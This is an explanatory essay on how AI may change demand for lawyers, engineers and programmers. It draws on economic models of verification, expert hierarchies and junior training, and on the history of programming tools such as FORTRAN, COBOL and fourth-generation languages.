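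But the spreadsheet made financial analysis cheaper, and companies ordered more of it. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites a count of 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. That supports the optimists, since lawyers and senior engineers are more like accountants than clerks. Rutt adds that the new financial analysts were generally different people from the old bookkeepers, with different training.

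More recent figures are less consistent. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the US had lost 340,000 accountants in five years, which would cancel more than half of that gain if the two counts cover the same jobs. Companies were complaining of a shortage, so falling demand probably wasn't the cause. Bookkeeping hasn't declined steadily either. FRED's *Employed full time*, a government data series, shows 1.1 million full-time clerks in 2000, 657,000 in 2019 and 890,000 in 2025. A broader count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives 1.53 million for 2025, down from 1.73 million in 2016.

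### When AI also decides and checks

An engineer's output is limited to 1.43 times its current level if AI takes over only the 12 hours a week spent on execution and people still do the other 28. If AI also takes over half of those 28 hours, output per engineer rises to 40 ÷ 14, or about 2.86 times its current level. All the engineers would then keep their jobs only if clients ordered about 186% more work. If clients ordered 50% more, about half of the engineers would be enough.

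Each additional hour of work that AI takes over raises output by more than the one before. Taking over the first 12 hours raised output by 43%, but taking over 7 of the last 14 would double it.

Rutt thinks AI will keep moving into more senior work. Coding tools began with routine code, may go on to design whole systems, and may eventually turn a business's needs directly into specifications. He does not expect the last step soon, because a model cannot sit in a meeting where the head of sales and the compliance team want different things, the old system can do neither, and the budget covers only half the cost.

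Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation can lose a third of its jobs without disappearing, as bookkeeping did. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel followed the occupations that writers on automation most often named as vulnerable, and found little sign that their job losses were accelerating. Both studies predate AI that can write and program well.

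### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will limit what AI can add to the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The cost of producing work with AI falls as computers and data improve, but the cost of checking it depends on human time. Their formula for that cost is

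cost of checking = expert's wage × time until an error shows ÷ expert's experience

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent, and whoever approved it is responsible throughout. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can spot trouble before it happens. Companies can safely use AI where it costs less than a person and they are willing to pay for its work to be checked. Where AI is cheap but checking is too expensive, they have a reason to release the work unchecked.

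The model multiplies two kinds of labour together. One is judgment, meaning the hours people spend on things nobody can yet measure, weighted by their experience. The other is measurable work, which people and checked AI can do interchangeably:

effective labour = judgment^(1 − α) × measurable work^α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and the economy has 10 units each of measurable work and judgment, which gives 10 units of effective labour. If AI raises measurable work to 1,000 units, effective labour rises to 100, and one more unit of judgment adds ten times as much as before.

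The model includes several ways for experts to lose the well-paid work it seems to promise them. When a check becomes measurable, for example because an automated test can do it, AI can compete for it. Experts help this happen, because their corrections become training data for the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Experts may also become so expensive that companies stop paying for checks. Catalini and colleagues warn companies against using AI to check AI, since both may have the same blind spots. A conventional test program avoids that problem, but it can only check what someone thought to specify.

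The value of a human check depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose 2 in every 100 AI-drafted contracts contain an error that costs the client $50,000, and a lawyer's review catches half of them. The review saves the client $500 per contract on average. If better AI reduces the errors to 2 in every 10,000, the same review saves $5. A client who is free to choose would stop paying for it, even though the lawyer still catches half the errors.

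Catalini and colleagues contrast their model with a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does every task that economic growth depends on. Human work then only adds to what machines produce, so more AI no longer makes an expert's hour more valuable. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Total wages are no lower than before AGI, but their share of the economy falls towards zero. Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed". Catalini and colleagues disagree because they expect unchecked AI to waste resources on work that only looks useful. Their reply holds as long as people can catch errors that AI systems miss.

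### Keeping people responsible

Earlier tools such as COBOL failed to replace specialists. This is good evidence against the idea that restaurant owners will soon replace engineers, but weaker evidence against the idea that AI will take over deciding and checking, which those tools could not do.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest making a person legally responsible for the work. This could preserve the profession without preserving many jobs, since one person can sign for the output of many AI agents. A rule requiring thorough review would protect more jobs, but clients would have to pay for the review, and some of the new clients optimists hope for could no longer afford the work.

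Clients might also come to rely on insurance. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to guarantee the results of AI work and cover the losses when it fails. They still see a role for people in judging those risks, but a client with such a guarantee might not care whether a lawyer had read the contract.

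## The view that experts gain while juniors lose their place

Because computers took over the simpler bookkeeping tasks, bookkeepers' pay rose while their numbers fell. Autor and Thompson expect the same in any occupation that loses its simpler tasks and keeps the harder ones.

In law and software engineering, the simpler tasks mostly belong to juniors. Some economists therefore expect AI to make partners and senior engineers more valuable while taking away the work juniors do. They call this seniority-biased technological change, which lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. American payroll data fit this idea. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, while experienced workers show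 no comparable gap.

The theory behind this view explains why AI might raise experts' earnings and why firms might stop training their successors.

### Why experts work with juniors

The economist Luis Garicano explained the structure of professional firms in his 2000 paper "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production". Experts' time is scarce and most problems don't need it, so firms have less knowledgeable workers try every problem first. These workers solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, as a hospital resident calls the attending physician about an unusual case.

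Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share F of them. The worker then brings the expert 1 − F questions per period. If each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's period, the number of workers one expert can serve is

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F))

If answering a question takes a quarter of the expert's period (h = 0.25) and workers solve 60% of problems themselves, one expert can serve 10 workers. If workers solve 80%, one expert can serve 20. The workers' success rate has risen by a third, but they ask half as many questions, so the expert can serve twice as many of them.

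Answering other workers' questions makes an expert much more productive. An expert who can solve 90% of all problems solves 0.9 problems per period when working alone. Ten workers who can each solve 60% solve 6 between them without help, and 9 if the expert answers their questions. The expert's time then adds 3 problems per period instead of 0.9.

### AI that works alone and AI that assists

Ide and the economist Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of firm in "Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy" (2025). Garicano (2025) sets out their argument in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*. A firm can use AI to attempt problems in place of a worker, to answer workers' questions in place of an expert, or to work without any people. Who gains depends largely on whether the AI is autonomous, meaning it can attempt a problem without a person.

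Suppose an autonomous AI can solve the same 60% of problems as the workers. Ide and Talamàs assume at first that there are always more problems than computers can handle. An owner of computing power can then always use it to solve 0.6 problems per period, so nobody can rent it for less than that. Human workers may have earned more before AI, perhaps 0.7, because experts competed to hire them. The expert then kept 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2. With AI workers at 0.6 each, the expert keeps 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3. The pay of people who can solve 60% of problems falls to 0.6 because they now compete with AI that costs that much.

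Autonomous AI makes an expert's helpers cheaper, which benefits people who know enough to use them. Garicano told the research group Epoch AI that the best experts might then be paid like football stars. Hundreds of millions of people can watch the same World Cup final, and no number of weaker players can replace Lionel Messi, so being slightly better is worth a great deal. An excellent engineer directing many coding agents could reach a similarly large market.

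AI that can only assist has the opposite effect, because a person still has to attempt every problem. If such an AI can help with any problem in the easiest 70%, a newcomer who could solve 40% alone can now solve 70%, while a colleague who could already solve 75% gains nothing. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) cites a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34% but helped the most skilled agents little. Garicano thinks this result is consistent with the fall in junior hiring, because some firms use AI to help their juniors and others use it to replace them.

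Experts' gains from autonomous AI can also shrink as the AI improves. The table is still based on the assumptions that each question takes a quarter of the expert's time and that the rent for AI equals the value of what it could produce alone.

| Share of problems AI can solve | AI workers per expert | Earnings of an expert who can solve 90% | Earnings of an expert who can solve 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
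| 60% | 10 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 40 | 0.9 (works alone) | 3.6 |

When AI improves from 60% to 80%, the less able expert directs twice as many AI workers but earns a third less, because the AI leaves fewer problems that only a person can solve. The same improvement barely changes the 99% expert's earnings. Once AI matches the less able expert, that expert has nothing to add. Garicano therefore expects fewer people to have superstar earnings as AI advances.

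These results also depend on computing power being scarce relative to the problems worth solving. If computing power becomes so plentiful that AI can attempt all of them at almost no cost, autonomous AI with expert knowledge could leave people very little to do. Garicano calls this case "Full dystopia (or utopia?)". If AI reaches expert level but still needs a person to act, he expects a "Great Compression" in which everyone's output is similar and pay differences narrow.

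Experts therefore gain at juniors' expense only if AI can work alone and its knowledge still falls clearly short of theirs. In September 2025 Garicano thought that AI mostly lacked expert judgment and that firms were using it mainly to automate work. AI has improved considerably since, so some senior professionals may already be closer to the 90% expert in the table than to the 99% one.

### The supervision threshold

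In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano describes a "supervision threshold" that separates people who can direct AI from people who compete with it. Drafting a standard confidentiality agreement falls below the threshold. Seeing that an unusual business structure needs its own contract language falls above it, as does noticing a subtle security flaw in AI-written code.

Nearly everyone starts a career below the threshold. Juniors used to rise above it while doing work that clients paid for. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that a profession of partners and AI agents would be very hard to enter. Long before AI could draft a contract, economists were studying whether anyone would pay to train newcomers.

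### Becker's problem

The economist Gary Becker distinguished training that is useful only at one firm from general training, which is useful at any firm. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 teaching a graduate skills that make them worth $50,000 a year more anywhere in the profession. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer the graduate up to $50,000 a year more. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the graduate, and either way it doesn't recover the $200,000. Firms therefore have little reason to pay for general training.

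Becker argued that workers should pay for their training, since they collect the benefit. But newcomers seldom have the money. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, gives the example of someone who asks a famous sushi chef to close the restaurant and teach only them. The chef might reasonably ask for five million dollars.

The training bargain solved the problem because juniors' work covered the cost of training them. Garicano notes that a law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400–600 an hour, more than enough to cover the salary, so the firm recovered its costs before the associate could leave. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) showed in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* that apprentices in such arrangements work harder than is efficient, partly on tasks unrelated to what they are learning.

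### Why training takes so long

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how a firm would run this bargain to maximize its profit. The trainee has no savings, cannot borrow and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. If the firm teaches everything at once, the trainee leaves without paying. The firm therefore teaches gradually, keeping back enough to make staying worthwhile.

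Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth 100 a year, and the firm and the trainee both discount the future at 10% a year, so that 100 next year is worth about 90 today. A trainee with one year to go will stay only if they could earn no more than about 90 a year elsewhere. With two years to go the limit is about 82, and it is lower still for trainees with more years left. The firm can therefore let the trainee's output grow by about 10% a year, and it keeps that output until training ends.

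This growth cancels out the discounting, so each year of the trainee's work is worth the same to the firm, in today's terms, as the first year. The firm's total gain is the first year's output multiplied by the length of training. Longer training gives the firm more years but a lower starting point:

- 5 years of training starts at 61 and brings the firm 303.
- 10 years starts at 37 and brings it 368.
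- 15 years starts at 22 and brings it 335.

The firm earns the most when training lasts 10 years. The trainee then starts at 37% of full output, which is 1 ÷ e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule". The firm teaches the first 37% for free, because the trainee has nothing to offer in return, and the trainee works in exchange for the rest. The share is the same whatever the discount rate, but training lasts longer when people are more patient. At a discount rate of 5% a year, training would last 20 years.

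In this model, teaching doesn't have to be slow. Garicano and Rayo's first draft, *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), allows the expert to pass on all their knowledge in the first period at no cost. Training lasts for years only because the junior needs that long to pay for it.

### The expertise leverage ratio

AI damages the bargain by doing the work that juniors pay with. The firm gains nothing from a trainee who can do only what AI already does almost for free. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add this to their model, along with the possibility that AI makes fully trained people more productive. They find that the effect on careers depends on the expertise leverage ratio:

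expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

The first version of the paper divided the graduate's value by AI's standalone output, and some descriptions of the theory still use that definition.

Garicano and Rayo prove that if a graduate's output is more than e times what AI can produce alone, a career is at least as profitable as it was before AI and training takes just as long. This follows from the 1/e rule, under which a profit-maximising firm would start the trainee at 1/e of a graduate's output even without AI. If that level is above what AI can do, AI has taken over only work below the trainee's starting level.

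When the ratio is below e, the usual starting level is too low, because a trainee there produces nothing that AI can't. The firm has to teach more for free before the trainee becomes useful, which leaves it less knowledge to sell. Training is shorter and earns the firm less than at a higher ratio. The table applies the same arithmetic to invented figures, with a discount rate of 10%.

| Case | Graduate's output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Trainee starts at | Years of training | Value to the firm |
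|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | – | – | 37 | 10 | 368 |
| Above the threshold | 150 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 10 | 552 |
| Below the threshold | 120 | 80 | 1.5 | 80 | 4.1 | 324 |
| AI improves further | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 100 | 1.8 | 182 |

With a ratio of 5, the firm has more reason to hire juniors than before AI, because AI has made graduates 50% more productive and has barely affected the work trainees would do. With a ratio of 1.5, training is worth 12% less to the firm than before, and it may still hire. With a ratio of 1.2, training is worth half as much as before, and the firm will not hire a junior if recruiting and supervising one costs it 200. Garicano and Rayo warn that further progress in AI could end whole careers in this way.

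A ratio below e doesn't always make training less profitable. If AI raises the graduate's output to 150 and a novice needs to produce 75 to beat AI, the ratio is only 2, but the firm earns about 520, well above the original 368. Careers with a ratio above e are guaranteed to be safe, but below e the outcome depends on how much AI has added to the graduate's output.

In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Luis Rayo describes this to Kellogg Insight as a race between the floor and the ceiling. The floor is what a trainee must be able to do to be useful, and the ceiling is what a fully trained person can do with AI. AI raises both. To find out which is rising faster, he suggests, a company would have to track both what its best-trained people produce with AI and what AI produces alone. This output would be easier to measure for a team that closes standard insurance claims than for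 a partner whose value lies partly in keeping a client for twenty years.

The race matters more than the exact figure of 2.718, which comes from a model where teaching costs nothing and the firm keeps everything a trainee produces. Associates at large law firms earn good salaries, and partners spend billable hours correcting their work, so in practice the ratio probably has to be higher before a junior pays off.

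### When juniors learn from weaker mentors

Ide studies a loss that could occur even if every newcomer still finds a job. In his model, juniors pick up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. Each expert can oversee only a limited amount of work, which is divided between machines and juniors.

Suppose a profession has 100 experts and 100 newcomers. If each project needs four juniors, the 25 best experts take on and train all the newcomers. If AI halves the number of juniors per project, each of those experts takes two newcomers, and the other 50 go to the next 25 experts. Nobody is unemployed, and more projects get done, but half of the newcomers learn from less able experts.

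In the long run, output in Ide's model grows each generation by the factor

(number of juniors per expert)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when outstanding experts are more common. Automation leaves fewer juniors per expert, so growth slows. Ide draws his charts with 1.7 juniors per expert and θ = 0.5, which makes output grow by 30% a generation. Suppose AI then takes over enough work to leave 1.4 juniors per expert, and does it twice as productively as they did. Before counting the cost of the machines, output jumps by 36% at once, but then grows by only 18% a generation. Output is still 1% higher three generations later than it would have been without the AI, and 8% lower by the fourth.

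Juniors could keep their places with the best experts if they could pay for them, but their wages cannot fall below zero and they can't borrow the difference. So when the best experts cut junior places, they don't take into account what those places would have been worth to juniors. Ide sees a sign of this limit in how few applicants the top firms accept, about 0.6% at McKinsey and about 1% at Boston Consulting Group, though he acknowledges that such firms are also selecting for talent.

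The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects. A partner who needs half as many associates on each deal but handles three times as many deals trains more people than before. In the model, technologies that create new work for juniors also speed up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, possibly because the time savings have been small or partners' attention is limited.

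Direct evidence on where displaced graduates go is scarce. Ide mentions reports that some are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and cites studies finding that graduates who started at worse employers because of a weak job market still earned less years later. His baseline model assumes that all routine work teaches equally well. If Wilkins's doubts about late-night document review are justified, AI could take over much of it without harming training, provided firms kept their juniors.

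### How one firm's saving becomes the profession's loss

Suppose a junior now costs a firm $200,000 more to train than their work brings in, and the training later adds $1 million to the value of their work over a career. The training is worthwhile for the profession and its clients. But most of the million goes to the graduate, in pay, and to whichever firms employ them later. If the firm that trained them can expect to recover only $100,000, it loses $100,000 on each junior it hires.

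A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their wages and can still recruit experienced people whom other firms have trained. It adds only slightly to the shortage of experienced people, and all firms share the effect. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be nobody left to recruit. Rayo fears that, in the worst case, society would start losing knowledge instead of accumulating it, because there would no longer be people able to direct AI to do more than it can alone.

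The software blog emptysqua.re applies this argument to engineers and suggests that companies might train graduates who commit to staying for several years. Companies that refused to train anyone would then struggle to hire. The blog compares the arrangement to indentured servitude and predicts that it would lower pay, profits and output, because the freedom to change jobs was a major reason Silicon Valley overtook the Boston area.

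Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more hopeful about the long run. In their model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, juniors learn by doing them, and some become seniors each year. The number of seniors is stable when as many juniors qualify as seniors leave, so in the long run

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave each year ÷ share of juniors who become seniors each year

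If 10% of seniors leave each year and 5% of juniors become seniors, the profession needs two juniors per senior to replace those who leave. This ratio depends on the two rates and not on either group's productivity, so AI that only makes people faster leaves it at two.

The transition is painful, however. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, 10 seniors who do six each and 20 juniors who do two each. If AI lets each senior do nine, the seniors cover 90 tasks and the firm needs only 5 juniors for the rest. Five juniors are too few to replace the seniors who leave, so junior hiring gradually recovers until the firm has about 8 seniors and 15 juniors. The ratio of juniors to seniors is then about the same as before, but the firm has about a quarter fewer people because the model holds the number of tasks fixed.

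Friebel and colleagues call people who graduate during the freeze a "lost cohort". They have fewer chances to work and learn, and the next cohort benefits from the resulting shortage of seniors. If the change in productivity is large, firms can swing several times between hiring too few juniors and too many. Firms in this model can always hire juniors again when they need them, but in Garicano and Rayo's model juniors may no longer pay for themselves, in which case a shortage of seniors doesn't bring the jobs back.

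### Learning faster with AI

One reply is that AI can teach. Garicano, who is worried about the training ladder, told Epoch AI that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant seemed to keep some of what they had learned after it was switched off. How the tool responds matters, though. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows competitive programmers, cites an experiment in which students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of full solutions avoided a drop in performance on exams taken without it.

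Faster learning would help protect the supply of experts, but it would not bring back the junior jobs. If AI lets 20% of juniors qualify each year instead of 5%, Friebel and colleagues' formula gives one junior for every two seniors, down from two juniors for every senior. They find that faster learning is the only kind of AI shock in their model that permanently turns a firm's pyramid into a diamond, with more people in the middle than at the bottom.

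In Garicano and Rayo's theory, the firm can already teach juniors quickly but chooses not to. If juniors can learn from an AI tutor much of what a firm used to teach them, they arrive more useful, but the firm has less knowledge to offer in exchange for their work. AI tutoring therefore doesn't settle who pays for training.

Catalini and colleagues call the disappearance of routine work the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise grows from both theory and practice, and practice matters more in fields where knowledge is tacit. They think AI can generate realistic, personalised simulations that teach more efficiently than on-the-job training. These could fill the gap, but they describe the change as a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". For people whose families can't pay, this brings back the problem that the training bargain solved, unless lenders or governments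 finance simulated practice as they do university degrees.

### Paying for training in new ways

Firms could also decide to train juniors at a loss and design the work around learning. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors do a share of the work that AI can't yet do, without AI help. The results will be worse for a time, and the firm has to accept that. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* gives the reason for making juniors work unaided. Today's senior professionals developed their judgment by struggling with hard cases, making mistakes and getting honest corrections, and a memo written with a lot of AI help can look the same as one whose writer learned from writing it.

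Juniors might not need live cases for all of their training. *The Capability Transfer* points to historians, who train on decisions other people made centuries ago. They reconstruct what someone knew before the outcome was clear, and compare the decision with other cases. A law firm has files on hundreds of old deals that associates could work through in the same way, without their mistakes harming a client.

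Someone still has to pay for the hours spent on training. Rayo suggests that trainees could repay a firm by working for lower pay for an extended period afterwards, or that governments could offer grants and loans, though he notes that either option is expensive. Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment, and also suggests that competing firms could train people jointly. Both economists want universities to do more, so that graduates can already do better than AI alone when they start work. That gets harder each time AI improves, and by the end of a four-year degree the AI on the market may well be better than the one students were prepared for.

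### Juniors who do senior work

The most optimistic reply is that juniors will skip the routine work and do what seniors used to do. Rayo thinks this could happen if the ceiling rises fast enough. Associates would start on more advanced tasks, bill more for them, and still have plenty left to learn. A second-year associate might use an AI that drafts the documents to run a small acquisition that once went to someone with six years' experience.

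Whether this works depends on who catches the AI's mistakes. An associate with a year's experience may not notice that the AI has left out an unusual protection the client needed. Axios describes the risk of producing lawyers who supervise AI without the judgment to know when it is wrong. The risk is smaller for software with thorough automated tests.

If juniors with AI can do senior work well, the prediction that experts will gain is also doubtful. Clients would have less reason to pay for twenty years of experience, and experts' pay would fall towards everyone else's, as in Garicano's Great Compression. Garicano thinks managers can choose between using AI to replace juniors and using it to help them, but he expects many to replace them because the savings come sooner.

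## Programming languages and tools that were meant to replace programmers

Since the 1950s, companies have repeatedly sold tools that promised to do away with most programmers, and the number of programmers has kept growing. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science lecturer, describes a pattern that has recurred roughly once a decade since 1959. Someone announces that programmers will soon be unnecessary, the kind of programming they have in mind does fade, and more people than before become programmers. People who take the hopeful view of AI often cite this history. Whether it supports their view depends on what each tool took over and what else was making the profession grow.

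### Programming before compilers

The first computers could follow only simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding it to another. Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote these instructions one by one, either as numeric codes (machine language) or as short names for those codes (assembly language). Grace Hopper, who programmed Harvard's Mark I computer in the 1940s, recalled that its manual only listed the codes, so she and her colleagues, who were called "coders", had to work out the rest.

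John Backus of IBM later called programming in the early 1950s a "black art" in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976). Programmers started each problem from scratch because they could not read one another's programs well enough to adapt them. One IBM machine could hold only 150 numbers in memory and read the rest from loops of paper tape. It once gave wrong results at regular intervals, and its operators found that someone had glued a loop into a Möbius strip, which made the machine read every number backwards on every second turn.

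Many programmers took pride in their skill, and Backus, who called them a "priesthood", thought this pride made them hostile to anything that would open programming to others. They welcomed help with clerical drudgery but mocked the idea that a machine could write an efficient program, and some objected to entering numbers in decimal. When Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT built the first system that translated algebraic formulas into instructions, other programmers almost entirely ignored it.

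Their doubts also had a practical basis. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, explains that early "automatic programming" systems made computers run five to ten times more slowly, at a time when computers were extremely expensive. Promoters claimed that some of these systems could almost understand what users wanted, but the systems were clumsy and full of exceptions.

### What FORTRAN automated

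Backus started the FORTRAN project because programming had become expensive. In 1954 a computer centre typically spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging therefore accounted for as much as three-quarters of the cost of running the centre, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper.

FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, is a language that resembles algebra. A compiler translates it into machine instructions. To find one root of a quadratic equation, a programmer could write a single line:

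`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The compiler put the steps in order, produced the instructions for each, and avoided calculating B/2.0 twice, but the programmer still had to know that this was the right formula.

Backus feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at only half the speed of hand-written ones, so his team put most of its effort into making the compiler produce efficient code. Most customers who heard about the plan did not believe it would work. The team kept expecting to finish in about six months but took more than two years. The finished compiler's code was so efficient that it startled experienced programmers and often astonished the compiler's own designers.

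*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong because of a mistake in one of his statements, which he had to find and correct. He estimated that writing the program by hand would have taken three days, not counting debugging. The team admitted that one job chosen by a system's own designers is poor evidence. An early report by the team had predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and the programmer's mistake showed that this was too hopeful.

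Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that a working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language, and that programs ran at about the same speed. The saving was slightly smaller than the FORTRAN team had aimed for, which was to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth. Each line of FORTRAN produced about seven instructions on average, so the cost fell less than the amount of writing did. Planning the calculation and checking the results probably took nearly as long as before.

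Programming and debugging had made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by computer, so cutting their cost by 75% lowered the total by about 38% to 56%. Customers then had to order four times as many programs to keep the same number of programmers busy. That required a price elasticity of demand of about 3 if programming was half of the cost, and about 1.7 if it was three-quarters. Both figures are plausible for a young industry, judging by Bessen's estimates.

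FORTRAN spread quickly. A year after its release, more than half of 26 computer centres surveyed used it for most of their problems. It also made new kinds of program practical. Its early users wrote programs to play chess and to prove theorems in geometry, and some felt that doing so in machine code would have been virtually impossible.

Backus's team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs. FORTRAN became a standard language in both fields, so some programming moved to people whose main job was something else. But specialists did not run out of work. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* cites a 1967 study that found 100,000 American programmers and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Some New York firms were so short of staff that they sent programming work to inmates at Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release.

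### COBOL and managers who would read code

A committee of computer manufacturers and large users in business and government designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960 for work such as payrolls and accounts. Its instructions resemble English, so `TOTAL = AMOUNT` in FORTRAN becomes `MOVE AMOUNT TO TOTAL` in COBOL. Jean Sammet, one of the designers, recalled in a history excerpted in XPUB's *Materials* that the designers expected novices to write COBOL and managers to read it. They gave little thought to how easy it would be to learn, and never set a test of whether managers could read it.

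Programming in COBOL remained a specialist's job. Shneiderman argues in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* that this is because working out what a program means is at least as hard as learning its notation. For example, a manager can read `MOVE AMOUNT TO TOTAL` without knowing whether the total should include last month's refunds.

COBOL took over a lot of programmers' work. It hid most of the differences between machines, so programmers could take their knowledge, and often their programs, from one employer to another. Roger Clarke, an information systems consultant, says programmers seemed to write about as many lines a day in such languages as in assembly language. Because each line did more, they got more done, and the job required less skill. Shneiderman says COBOL greatly helped business computing expand, which raised demand for programmers.

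Salespeople promised more than the languages' designers had. General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would let managers do their own programming. IBM advertised its language PL/I with "Susie Meyers", a young woman with no programming experience who could supposedly handle both business and scientific work. According to a 2013 book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, employers wanted such languages to replace skilled programmers with cheaper staff and also to help skilled programmers finish difficult systems on time. The review calls these expectations inconsistent. Programming languages did not fully meet either one.

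### Application development without programmers

By the early 1980s many companies had more requests for programs than their programmers could handle. *Replacing Old Applications*, a 1983 article in *EDP Analyzer*, a newsletter for computing managers, estimated the backlog at perhaps two years of work. The consultant James Martin had proposed a way around such backlogs in his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*, which popularised the term "fourth-generation language".

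FORTRAN and COBOL are third-generation languages, in which the programmer spells out the steps. In a fourth-generation language, the user describes the result instead. To total a company's sales by region, a COBOL program opens the file, reads each record, adds the amount to the right total and prints the totals at the end. In SQL, the best-known language of the newer kind, a single sentence is enough:

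`SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region`

EDP Analyzer (1975) had already described languages easier than COBOL in which people who were not programmers could write procedures. Willison, in *Application development without programmers*, quotes a preface in which Martin predicted that many programmers would instinctively oppose his methods because the methods changed the nature of their jobs. Also in 1981, a small British company sold a program called The Last One, which generated BASIC programs from the user's menu choices. Its creator meant it to be the last program a human would need to write.

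SQL, spreadsheets and report builders date from this period and are still used. Office staff and analysts used them to get answers without waiting for a programmer. But somebody still had to design the database, decide what counted as a sale, and keep everything correct as the business changed. Programmers also adopted SQL and now write it inside larger programs.

In 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* still called programming a profession with no future. A specialist it interviewed said that fourth-generation languages halved development time, and that American students were turning away from computer science because demand was shrinking. In the following decades programming became one of the largest and best-paid professions.

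In the 1980s and early 1990s, makers of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools tried to automate the work that came before coding. Analysts used the tools to draw diagrams of a company's data and of how information moved between departments. The tools checked that the diagrams were consistent with one another, and the more ambitious products generated COBOL from them. In principle, a company would need analysts and hardly any coders.

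A diagram detailed enough to produce a working system contains nearly as many decisions as the code, so drawing one required people who already knew how to design software. The diagrams also went out of date when programmers later changed the code by hand. CASE tools found lasting use mainly among analysts and database designers, and most companies still employed programmers to write their code.

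AI researchers lowered their ambitions in the same period. *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou et al., 2023) recounts how projects to store programmers' knowledge in computer systems set out to replace programmers but ended up assisting them. MIT's Programmer's Apprentice, for example, handled routine details while a person made the larger decisions and checked its work. In the 1990s government agencies built libraries of free software components for programmers to reuse, but nobody used them. A component seldom did exactly what a new program needed, and even when it did, it often did not fit the program's design.

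Mohammadi and colleagues quote the computer scientist David Parnas, who called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language". On his account, people still had to give the computer exact instructions, and each new tool changed the language they used.

### Brooks and the limits of a single tool

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, explained in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) why new tools kept disappointing their buyers. He divided the difficulty of software into accidental and essential parts. Accidental difficulty, such as writing machine instructions or waiting hours for a test run, comes from the tools and machines of the day. Essential difficulty lies in working out what the program should do and making its data, rules and parts fit together.

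Brooks thought the essential part would stay hard for four reasons. Large programs have an enormous number of parts, few of them alike. They have to fit other systems and human rules that follow no common logic. Users keep asking for changes. No single picture shows how a program works in the way that a floor plan shows a house, which made tools based on diagrams less promising.

As with AI that takes over only execution, the gain from a tool depends on how much of the work it removes. Removing half doubles output, and a tenfold gain requires removing 90%. Brooks believed that high-level languages and other inventions had already removed most of the accidental work. He therefore predicted that no single tool or management method would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

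FORTRAN's results fit this account. It cut the cost of an instruction to about a quarter, so roughly three-quarters of the work of assembly programming must have been accidental. Later tools therefore had less accidental work to remove. If half of the remaining work was accidental, a successor that removed all of that half could only have doubled output.

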